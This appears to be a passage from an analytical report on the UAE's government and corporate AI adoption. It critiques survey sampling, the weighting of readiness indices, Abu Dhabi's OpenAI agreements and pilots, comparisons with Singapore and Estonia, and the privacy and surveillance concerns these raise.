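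KPMG announced the Emirati results that October in *97 percent of UAE residents now use AI* (2025). The 97% had used AI "for work, study, or personal purposes", which covers almost any use. KPMG sells advice on AI and gains when clients think everyone else is using it. But Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust, attitudes and use of AI UAE snapshot* that the university's researchers led the design, data collection and analysis.

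In its headline, KPMG called the respondents "residents" and used "now" for answers that were at least eight months old. Gulf News went further with the headline *UAE leads global AI adoption with 97% of residents using it*, although its article put the country at the forefront only in the Middle East. KPMG had made the weaker claim that the UAE was ahead of "many other countries" in AI training and literacy, rather than in adoption.

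In the same survey, 89% of UAE respondents reported experiencing benefits from AI, compared with 83% across all 47 countries. The difference is small, and people almost everywhere gave similar answers. More than half of respondents worldwide were unwilling to trust AI. In the UAE, 84% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if they had some assurance that it was trustworthy.

### Who answers an online survey

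Chance alone could not have moved the 97% very far. For a random sample of 1,000 people, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.011, or about one percentage point

But this formula only works if everyone in the country was equally likely to take part. People who join online panels tend to have internet access and spare time, and to be comfortable filling in forms, usually in one of a few languages. In the UAE that favours office workers over migrant labourers. Even a panel that matches the country's population by age, sex and region can include too many graduates.

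The possible error is large. Microsoft's 59.4% for the first half of 2025 means about 5.3 million users of working age, while 97% would mean 8.7 million. Suppose that half of working-age residents resemble the people on the panel, and that only 22% of the other half use AI. The share for everyone is then almost exactly Microsoft's:

(0.5 × 0.97) + (0.5 × 0.22) = 0.595

The split is invented, but it shows that both figures could be roughly accurate for the people they cover. Different definitions could also explain part of the gap, because Microsoft counts only generative AI and the survey covered AI in general.

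A result so close to 100% is also a poor basis for ranking countries. If 96% of respondents in India or China had used AI, the survey could not reliably show which country was ahead. The UAE result is still good evidence that AI use was already normal among connected, educated people there by the start of 2025, which gives some support to Altman's word "consistently".

### Workers and employers

More recent evidence about AI use at work comes from the AI Index, an annual compilation of data by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Over 80% of employees in the UAE regularly use AI at work, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE ranks among leading global AI hubs in AI Index 2026* (2026), a WAM report on the Index. This figure comes closer to measuring depth of use than the 97% figure does, because it counts only regular use at work. But the Index draws heavily on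 other organisations' data, and this figure may come from the Melbourne survey. If so, it has the same sampling problem and adds no independent support.

In the Melbourne survey, 66% of UAE respondents said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. If that figure and the 80% describe the same workforce, at least 14% of employees regularly use AI without knowing of any employer policy on it. Some of the country's adoption would then come from individual workers' choices, which fits poorly with Altman's description of a country that decided to go "all in".

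The UAE ranks high, but not first, for the share of job postings that ask for AI skills. In 2025 the share was 2.87%, according to The National's *UAE among top nations in AI adoption and talent retention* (2026). Singapore was first with 4.69%, and Hong Kong, Luxembourg, Spain, Canada and Poland were also ahead of the UAE. The United States had 2.6% and Britain 1.9%. These figures are harder to inflate than survey answers. However, they don't separate companies that want to build AI from those that want to use it, and a firm whose staff already use ChatGPT may never mention it in a job posting.

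A survey of civil servants would be the best test of what the UAE's government does with AI. Public First, a British research firm, surveyed 3,335 public workers online for its Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026. The index covered ten countries, including Singapore, India, the United States and Saudi Arabia, but not the UAE. Even if the UAE had been included, the sample of about 300 people per country would have given a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, too wide to separate countries with similar results.

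### How Oxford Insights ranks governments

The British consultancy Oxford Insights has published its Government AI Readiness Index eight times. The latest edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), ranks 195 countries on how far their governments can "harness AI to benefit the public". It combines 69 indicators into six groups, which the authors call pillars:

- *Policy capacity* covers the national AI strategy, the resources behind it and international cooperation.
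- *AI infrastructure* covers computing power, supporting technology and data.
- *Governance* covers principles, rules and compliance.
- *Public sector adoption* covers whether government tests AI and expands what works.
- *Development and diffusion* covers the AI industry, skills and the spread of AI through the economy.
- *Resilience* covers how well the country manages the social, economic, environmental and security risks.

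The UAE came 19th, and third in the Middle East and North Africa behind Saudi Arabia and Israel. Its scores vary widely:

| | UAE | Singapore | India | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall place | 19th | 7th | 27th | 8th | 1st |
| Policy capacity | 73.00 | 85.00 | 96.00 | 92.50 | 92.50 |
| AI infrastructure | 73.77 | 74.46 | 63.31 | 78.36 | 91.77 |
| Governance | 72.50 | 78.30 | 64.03 | 91.14 | 82.50 |
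| Public sector adoption | 97.27 | 92.50 | 79.07 | 49.02 | 92.87 |
| Development and diffusion | 57.34 | 64.15 | 54.85 | 74.67 | 88.16 |
| Resilience | 43.15 | 76.42 | 59.46 | 77.34 | 78.28 |

The UAE's best result in either ranking is second place in the world for public sector adoption, behind Estonia. That pillar is the only one on which the UAE ranks ahead of Singapore, and it is the part of the index closest to Altman's claim.

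Readiness indices usually reward plans more than use. The UAE scored 73 for policy capacity, the same as Argentina and Rwanda and well below the 100 that Egypt and Serbia received, even though it appointed an AI minister in 2017.

The adoption score is also an indirect measure of AI use. Iida and colleagues look at whether a government's digital policy encourages experiments with AI, and they treat its ability to deliver services online as a sign that it can expand successful experiments. A country with excellent online services can therefore score well even if its government uses little AI. Bangladesh scores 82.78 and China 49.02, but it is hard to believe that Bangladesh's government uses more AI than China's. Iida and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited access to data on Chinese deployments and that the index probably understates China's position.

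There is often a wide gap between having the foundations for digital government and using them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports in *Digital governments at a turning point* that progress in its 2025 digital government indices "remains concentrated in strategies, frameworks and enabling conditions", and that governments were less consistent in putting these to use.

### How the weights change the UAE's place

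The six pillars don't count equally. The following weights reproduce the totals that Oxford Insights published for France, Saudi Arabia and Estonia to two decimal places:

Total = 0.10 × policy capacity + 0.25 × infrastructure + 0.15 × governance + 0.15 × public sector adoption + 0.25 × development and diffusion + 0.10 × resilience

With these weights the UAE gets 69.86. Infrastructure and the AI industry make up half of the total, and public sector adoption only 15%. Keeping every score the same and changing only the weights gives very different results:

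| Weights | UAE | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| As in the published ranking | 19th | 7th |
| All six pillars equal | 25th | 9th |
| Half on public sector adoption, a tenth on each of the others | 10th | 5th |
| Half on infrastructure, half on public sector adoption | 3rd | 4th |
| Public sector adoption only | 2nd | 7th |

Equal weights hurt the UAE because they give more importance to resilience, its worst pillar, and less to infrastructure. No single weighting is correct, because resilience matters for judging whether a government can manage AI well, but there is good reason to ignore it when testing a claim about adoption. Even so, no choice of weights can put the UAE first.

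France scores higher than the UAE on every pillar except adoption, where it trails by 0.09 points. The UAE would therefore pass France only if adoption got more than 96% of the weight, and with that weighting Estonia would be ahead of both.

### How the indicators change it

Changes in design also make it hard to compare a country's rankings from year to year. In the 2024 edition, the UAE ranked first in its region and 13th of 188 governments according to the headline of *UAE government ranks 13th globally and first in MENA* (Al Khawaldeh, 2025), but 12th according to the article's text. That edition grouped 40 indicators into three pillars, which had equal weight according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. It also covered a narrower topic, how ready governments were to use AI in public services.

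The UAE's fall to 19th is not good evidence that its government got worse at AI. Between the same two editions, China rose from 23rd to 8th and Spain from 31st to 13th, which are suspiciously large moves for one year.

Mistakes in the data can also change a country's rank when its government has done nothing different. Oxford Insights published incorrect scores in December 2025 and replaced them in January 2026. BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025) reported the original ranks, with South Korea 8th and Vietnam 57th. The correction moved them to 5th and 45th.

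The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, is more open about this kind of uncertainty in its ranking of overall innovation. WIPO (2025) places the UAE between 27th and 33rd. It ranks the country 14th for innovation inputs but only 47th for outputs.

### Stanford's vibrancy ranking

Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* ranks 36 countries, mainly on how active their AI industry and research are. Its 2024 edition used 42 indicators grouped into eight pillars. The institute sets default weights based on its own view of what is important, but users can change them.

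*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and used fewer indicators. Ullah's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score* lists the UAE eighth, with 16.06 points out of 100. The United States had 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, and Singapore was sixth with 16.43. Ullah's article is a minor source, but Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the same scores for the top five.

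The scores are low because of how Stanford puts different indicators on one scale:

Indicator score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If the United States attracts $100 billion of investment and the lowest country none, a country with $5 billion scores only 5. Most countries therefore score close together, far behind the leader, and fourth place is less than two points above tenth. The UAE was 0.58 points behind Britain, which was fifth. If 1.5% of the total weight moved to an indicator on which the UAE scored 40 points higher than Britain, the UAE would gain 0.6 points on Britain, enough to overtake it if the two scored equally on the indicators that lost weight.

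Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* placed the UAE fifth in its previous edition, which used data for 2023. The UAE's drop since then is hard to interpret because Stanford has revised its 2023 rankings. Britain, for example, was originally third for that year, but the new edition puts it sixth.

Eighth place is impressive for a country of 11 million people, because Stanford's main ranking favours countries with a lot of research, investment and talent in total. Stanford also ranks countries per head, which should help a small country, but there the UAE is fourth at best, behind Luxembourg, Singapore and the United States.

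Neither version is a good measure of adoption, because papers, patents, investment and supercomputers mostly show who builds AI. A country can use a great deal of AI while importing nearly all of it. *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025), a review of AI rankings by the Portulans Institute, puts both the Stanford and Oxford Insights rankings in a category called "AI development & adoption", which combines two things that are separate in Altman's wording.

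### Where surveys and rankings disagree

The UAE does best on the measures closest to actual use of AI. The Melbourne survey, Microsoft's estimates and the Oxford Insights adoption pillar all put it at or near a very high level. They rely on different data (survey answers, computer records and assessments of government), so a single error is unlikely to explain all three results. Singapore is ahead of the UAE in both overall rankings and in job postings, which measure preparation, industry and demand for skills.

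Surveys and rankings conflict most over safety. In the Melbourne survey, 68% of UAE respondents thought current regulations were enough to make AI safe to use. Yet the country's resilience score of 43.15 is below the global average of 48 and the scores of Kenya and Peru. The two measures differ partly in scope, because resilience covers jobs and the environment as well as security. Respondents may also know little about the rules, or be reluctant to criticise them in a country that punishes people for damaging the state's reputation online. That reluctance is less likely to affect answers about whether someone has used a chatbot, although people may exaggerate their use of a technology their government promotes so heavily.

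## AI at work in Emirati government and companies

Individual projects show what AI does inside a ministry or an oil company, which surveys and rankings can't. The UAE has many such projects. Some were already running when Altman spoke, and others were contracts signed that same day.

### Commitments since 2017

The UAE made Omar Al Olama, then 27, its minister of state for artificial intelligence in October 2017 and launched a national AI strategy the same month. In 2019 the cabinet adopted the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031, which aims to make the country a world leader in AI by that year. Al Olama still has the job, and *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists him at an announcement in late November 2026 with the digital economy and remote work added to his title. Nine years with the same minister is good evidence for Altman's word "consistently", at least regarding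 commitment.

Abu Dhabi wants to become the world's first "AI-native" government. It is investing 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) in its digital services by 2027, according to *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026). That is more than $800 for each of the emirate's roughly four million residents, though not all of it will go on AI. "AI-native" has no agreed definition, so whether Abu Dhabi meets its goal will depend largely on how it defines the term.

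In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced a separate federal target, under which AI agents would transform half of the government's sectors, services and processes within two years. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop that one of them called the project's operational start, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The cabinet approved a full strategy only in late November, about three weeks after Altman's speech. It also endorsed FedAI, a shared system that will give government bodies AI models and tools from 17 initial partners.

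The strategy includes training 80,000 federal employees in AI and cutting the time government operations take by at least half. It also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90%, which is hard to interpret. A department that gets 95% of its decisions right can't become 90% more accurate, though it could make 90% fewer mistakes and get 99.5% right.

The meaning of "half" is also unclear. Suppose a ministry offers ten services, and two receive 90% of all applications. If the ministry gives five of the other eight to AI agents, it has transformed half its services, but the agents handle only about 6% of the applications. The deadline is unclear too. Two years from the original announcement would be April 2028, but Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the crown prince of Dubai, was still promising the change "within two years" in late November.

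### The four agreements

Altman's four agreements cover government, energy, investment and the sale of OpenAI's products across the country. The stages given below are as of 2 November, the day of the signing.

| Parties | Term | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi government and OpenAI | None announced | Machine-Readable Government: AI checks applications against official rules | Pilot running on food imports |
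| ADNOC, G42 (through Inception42) and OpenAI | Several years; exact length not announced | OpenAI Frontier for field planning, operations and trading | Signed; no rollout date announced |
| Mubadala, Inception42 and OpenAI | None announced | Investment analysis, finding opportunities and assessing risk | Signed |
| Inception42 and OpenAI | Five years | Bringing OpenAI's models to government, companies and education | Signed |

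Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) distinguishes the emirate's goal from its progress: "What exists today is a single pilot." That fairly describes the government project, and the other three agreements had not yet reached the pilot stage.

Mubadala's analysts could use AI to read company accounts, compare possible investments and look for risks they had missed. The benefit will be hard to measure, because investments take years to pay off and nobody will know what the fund would have bought without AI. Mubadala will also be buying from a supplier it partly owns, G42.

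The five-year agreement is the only one of the four that covers the whole UAE. WAM reports that OpenAI supplies models and engineers under the agreement, while Inception42 provides consultants who help large organisations use the models. But both companies are suppliers, so the agreement will increase adoption only if customers use what they offer. Inception42 signed three of the four agreements and is also working on the food-import pilot, so much of the programme depends on this one G42 subsidiary.

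### A food-import application, step by step

The Machine-Readable Government project has moved quickly. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, cites a senior Abu Dhabi official who dates the partnership to early 2026. By November the emirate's Agriculture and Food Safety Authority was using the system on food imports. WAM describes the pilot as "in production", which normally means that software is in real use, even if only in one small area.

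WAM also calls the project a world first, which is true only on a narrow definition. OpenFisca, a French project, has been turning tax and benefit rules into computer code since 2011, and New Zealand's government experimented with the same idea in 2018. Abu Dhabi adds an AI model that can read an applicant's documents and compare them with the rules.

The authority's Golden List, a separate scheme for reliable food importers, has rules that suit this approach. Importers on the list can bring products in without physical inspection or sampling. Virgin Radio Dubai's *Abu Dhabi launches golden food list for faster border clearance* gives the main conditions. In the following made-up example, an importer of frozen chicken asks to use the scheme.

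1. Officials and engineers turn the written rule into conditions that a computer can test:

   Eligible = (last five shipments cleared) AND (approved health certificate) AND (request made at least 24 hours before arrival)

2. The importer sends in a certificate and a request at 2pm on Wednesday, for a shipment due at 10am on Thursday. The AI system reads the documents and tests each condition.

3. The system reports that the importer meets the first two conditions but has given only 20 hours' notice. It links each finding to the clause behind it.

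4. An official looks at the findings and decides. She could refuse the fast route and send the chicken for inspection, or find that the shipment will arrive late enough to qualify.

Ordinary software could count the hours. AI is more useful for reading the certificate, which could come from any of dozens of countries and describe the product in unfamiliar terms, but it is also more likely to make mistakes there. A link to the clause helps the official check that the system applied the right rule, but not that it read the certificate correctly. She would have to open the certificate herself to check that, and she is less likely to do so when she works faster.

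Mistakes in the first step could do more damage than an official misreading one application, because a badly translated rule affects every application until somebody notices. But an error in a written rule is easier to find and correct than a habit that varies from one office to another.

The format can also help officials find rules that overlap or conflict, and test a change before making it, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026). For example, officials could run last year's applications against a 48-hour notice period to see how many would have failed.

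According to Essaid's headline, processing times will fall "from days to minutes", while CairoScene reports more cautiously that routine approvals "could" take minutes. Neither WAM nor CairoScene gives the number of applications the pilot has handled, its error rate or how often officials overrule it. Shorter clearance times alone would not show that AI was responsible, because the Golden List reduces waiting by removing inspections, which does not require AI.

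CairoScene also reports that "use cases" are active across 40 government entities. This figure probably includes Abu Dhabi's other uses of AI as well as the new system. The emirate has just over 40 entities, according to FoodNavigator-Asia's *UAE food sector embracing AI, cloud tech to drive efficiency* (2025), and it is unlikely that nearly all of them were already using a system whose first pilot was on food imports.

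### OpenAI Frontier at ADNOC

ADNOC will first use OpenAI Frontier to plan oil and gas fields. A field development plan sets out how many wells to drill, where and in what order to drill them, and what pipelines and facilities to build. Engineers usually make a computer model of the rock from seismic surveys and earlier wells, simulate how the oil would flow under different plans, and estimate what each plan would cost. If the cost is too high, they change the planned wells and run the simulation again.

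AI agents could do much of this work in parallel, with some running simulations while others estimate costs and check the results. ADNOC says the system could produce a complete plan in hours, which now takes months (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*). Human experts would still oversee major decisions. The time saving will be easy to check, but only years of production will show whether the plans are any better.

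The companies also want AI agents to study supply, demand, prices and profit margins before ADNOC extracts the oil. EconoTimes' *ADNOC Signs OpenAI Frontier Deal With G42, Gulf News Reports* (2026) describes this as combining field planning with crude valuation, which means working out what each type of oil will sell for.

A simplified example shows why this could be useful. Suppose that ADNOC can drill a well in one of two places, at the same cost. The first would produce 10,000 barrels a day of heavy oil, which sells for $4 less than the market price of $100. The second would produce 9,500 barrels a day of lighter oil at the full price:

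| Discount on heavy oil | First well's daily revenue | Second well's daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $4 a barrel | $960,000 | $950,000 |
| $6 a barrel | $940,000 | $950,000 |

An engineer who wants the most oil would always choose the first well, while a trader who expects the discount to grow to $6 would choose the second. Companies already make such calculations, but the two departments may share their forecasts only occasionally, and agents could update the comparison every day. The result would still depend on the price forecast, and no AI system could reliably have predicted this year's war and its effect on oil prices.

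The agreement also covers staff training and cybersecurity work through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. G42 will supply the computing from inside the UAE. Stanciuc notes that the companies have not disclosed the deal's value.

ADNOC was using AI long before this. It had already planned to use OpenAI's models for three operations in the ENERGYai programme, according to EconoTimes' *ADNOC Planned Three Uses for OpenAI Models in ENERGYai Program* (2026). AIQ, an Abu Dhabi company part-owned by ADNOC, later won a three-year, $340 million contract to supply ENERGYai and other AI tools for ADNOC's exploration and production business. A contract of that size is good evidence that ADNOC is serious about AI, though the announcement didn't name any specific OpenAI models.

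ADNOC's reported results are less convincing. When Al Jaber opened ADIPEC in 2025, he referred to an AI programme that "boosts production forecasts by 90%", in the words of Technical Review Middle East's *ADIPEC 2025 calls for AI-driven energy growth* (2025). Taken literally, that means ADNOC now expects to produce nearly twice as much oil, which can't be right. He may have meant that forecasts had 90% less error or that they were right 90% of the time, which are very different achievements. ADNOC has also estimated that more than 30 AI tools generated $500 million of value in 2023. Both figures come from ADNOC itself, and the second depends on what the company thinks it would have earned without the tools.

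### Systems already in use

The best-established of Abu Dhabi's systems is TAMM, a government app that offers more than 1,000 services to residents, businesses and visitors. In October 2025 the government added AutoGov, which renews licences, pays bills and books routine health appointments for people who have authorised it. Ruba Al Hassan, a senior official at Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, told a conference in October 2026 that she wanted people to forget that car registrations ever needed renewing.

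AutoGov is stronger evidence of adoption than any of the three agreements that existed only on paper, because ordinary people can already use it. But it is hard to tell how much of it is AI. Banks have paid customers' bills automatically for decades, and renewing a licence on a fixed date needs little more than a scheduled payment. Rashid's article doesn't give the number of residents who have turned AutoGov on, which would help show how widely people use it.

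The federal Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology, which Al Jaber also runs, has published more detailed results. Rasheed (2026), in *UAE revolutionises industrial transactions with AI*, reports that:

- some transactions now take five minutes, down from five days;
- investors can prepare a customs exemption application in one minute, down from 15;
- the ministry has removed 275 fields from its forms;
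- its employees save 14,600 working hours a year.

The ministry tested the services with 12 of the country's largest factories before introducing them more widely. The time saved is the strongest evidence of a benefit from AI in the federal government, but the ministry measured it itself, and AI may not account for all of it. Deleting 275 fields would have saved time even if people had continued to process every form. Much of the original five days was probably also waiting time, since few industrial permits need five days of continuous work.

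The saving in staff time is also smaller than it looks. If a full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, 14,600 hours is the work of about eight people. The figure equals exactly 40 hours a day for 365 days. That may be a coincidence, but it suggests that somebody estimated a daily saving and multiplied it by 365, counting weekends.

The ministry is preparing its services for Mira, an AI assistant for federal services that is due in March 2027. An investor could tell Mira, even in Emirati dialect, that he wants to open a factory, and it would find the permits he needs and help him apply. The ministry's results therefore cover both existing services and preparation for one that the public can't use yet.

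Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) promised a new platform for public servants in all of the emirate's entities by the second quarter of 2026. The number of weekly users would be better evidence of depth of use than another signed agreement.

### Singapore and Estonia

Singapore and Estonia are good comparisons because both are small, rich and known for digital government. They also ranked close to or ahead of the UAE on some of the usage measures and readiness indices.

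| Stage | UAE | Singapore | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | AI minister and strategy in 2017; agents in half of federal government within two years | National AI strategies in 2019 and 2023 | National AI strategy in 2019, with later updates |
| Pilots | AI checks on food imports, 2026 | Generative AI for small-claims cases, from 2023 | Bürokratt, an assistant for public services, from 2022 |
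| Working systems | TAMM with AutoGov; industry permits; ADNOC's tools | Pair, a chatbot for civil servants, since 2023 | Software that helps job counsellors, since 2020; satellite checks on farmland |
| Measured benefits | Figures from the industry ministry and ADNOC | Agencies' own figures; a published study of eye screening | Mostly agencies' own estimates |

The UAE does best on plans. It had an AI minister two years before either rival had a national strategy, and neither has promised to hand so much of its government's work to AI agents so soon. But Singapore had set up AI Singapore, a national research programme with S$150 million of funding, in May 2017, five months before the UAE appointed Al Olama. That programme was mainly about developing AI, so the UAE still has a good claim to have been first to commit to using it.

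The UAE has no such lead in working systems. Estonia's unemployment office has used machine learning since 2020 to estimate how likely each jobseeker is to stay out of work, so that counsellors can decide whom to help first. Estonia's farm-payments agency uses AI to check satellite images for whether farmers have mown their grassland, which saves inspectors many trips. Both systems were in use well before ChatGPT came out. Estonia also began testing Bürokratt about five years before Mira is due.

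Singapore's civil servants had their own chatbot within about a year of ChatGPT's launch. Singapore also has some better evidence of AI's benefits. Xie and colleagues estimated in The Lancet Digital Health in 2020 that letting AI read patients' eye photographs first, with people checking the doubtful ones, would cut the cost of screening for diabetic eye disease from $77 to $62 a patient. This was a forecast, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the technology. But they published their method and assumptions in a peer-reviewed journal, where other researchers could challenge them. The UAE's industry ministry could do the same for the method and assumptions behind its figure of 14,600 hours.

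ADNOC is the UAE's best case for being ahead of these rivals. Neither Singapore nor Estonia has a state company of comparable size that is trying to put AI agents into almost every part of its business. If ADNOC's rollout succeeds, the UAE could move ahead in how deeply it uses AI, but ADNOC had only just signed the contract when Altman spoke.

### Privacy, surveillance and scrutiny

Healthcare raises the most obvious privacy problem. Licensed health facilities in Abu Dhabi must normally join Malaffi, a system for exchanging medical records. By August 2025 it held 3.5 billion records from more than 3,000 facilities, or over 800 per resident. AI uses health data to predict who is at risk of diabetes, heart failure or kidney disease, but doctors remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment.

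Early warnings could save lives, but patients have limited control over how their records are used. Rashid reports that facilities can share records through Malaffi without a patient's written consent, and that it is unclear what permission AI analysis requires. Patients can ask to limit sharing, but it is unclear whether they can refuse AI analysis and still let their doctors see their records.

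Al Hassan says using AutoGov is optional. Using Mira may not be. The cabinet has approved it as the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services, according to Sky News Arabia's *"ميره" وFedAI* (2026). If "exclusive" means that the alternatives will close, people who don't want to deal with an AI assistant may have to use one.

In the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey by an American public relations firm, 86% of people in the UAE trusted the government to "do the right thing", compared with 53% across 28 other countries. Al Hassan attributes this to the government's record of keeping its promises. That may well be part of the reason, although reluctance to criticise the government could also raise the figure.

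The UAE's record on surveillance gives some of them reason to worry. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that somebody had tried to put spyware on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, and thought the government was probably responsible. A court later sentenced him to ten years in prison for his social media posts. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a government spying tool. The app's makers denied it. Other news organisations found links between the app and G42.

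A single app with data on a person's car, bills, licences and medical appointments would be very useful to a security service, although nothing above is evidence that the government uses TAMM or the food-import system to spy on anyone. The law offers little protection, because the UAE's 2021 data protection law exempts government bodies that handle personal data.

Abu Dhabi has published several safeguards for the Machine-Readable Government project. Officials make the final decisions, and the system links each finding to its rule. Computing takes place inside the UAE, the government owns the data, and nobody may use the data to train AI models. The last three safeguards protect the government from OpenAI and foreign states, but give residents little protection from the government.

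Another safeguard, CairoScene reports, is that the system is not meant to make autonomous decisions in cases that materially affect people's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. Food imports fit within that limit fairly easily. Business and freelance licences, which are also among the planned uses, are less straightforward because a foreigner's permission to live in the UAE can depend on having one. Even if an official makes the final decision on each licence, she will usually follow the AI's recommendation when she has hundreds to approve in a day.

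The food authority also has an ISO 42001 certificate, the first in its sector worldwide, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi Agriculture Authority first in sector to receive AI management ISO*. This international standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how staff assess its risks. Certification is a useful outside check on procedures, but it doesn't show that a particular system gives correct answers.

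Few institutions in the UAE could investigate if something went wrong. The Federal National Council, the closest thing the country has to a parliament, can only advise, and journalists risk prosecution for damaging the state's reputation. This concentration of power helps explain why the emirate can introduce AI so quickly. Al Hassan described meetings at which eight government groups agree on a goal before they start talking: "There is no more fighting. There is a discussion." In many countries, a privacy regulator or an opposition politician would do some of that fighting, and their objections would sometimes improve the system.

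Abu Dhabi could copy a partial remedy from Estonia, whose Data Tracker lets people log in and see which government agencies have looked at their personal data, and when. TAMM already has the users and logins to offer something similar.
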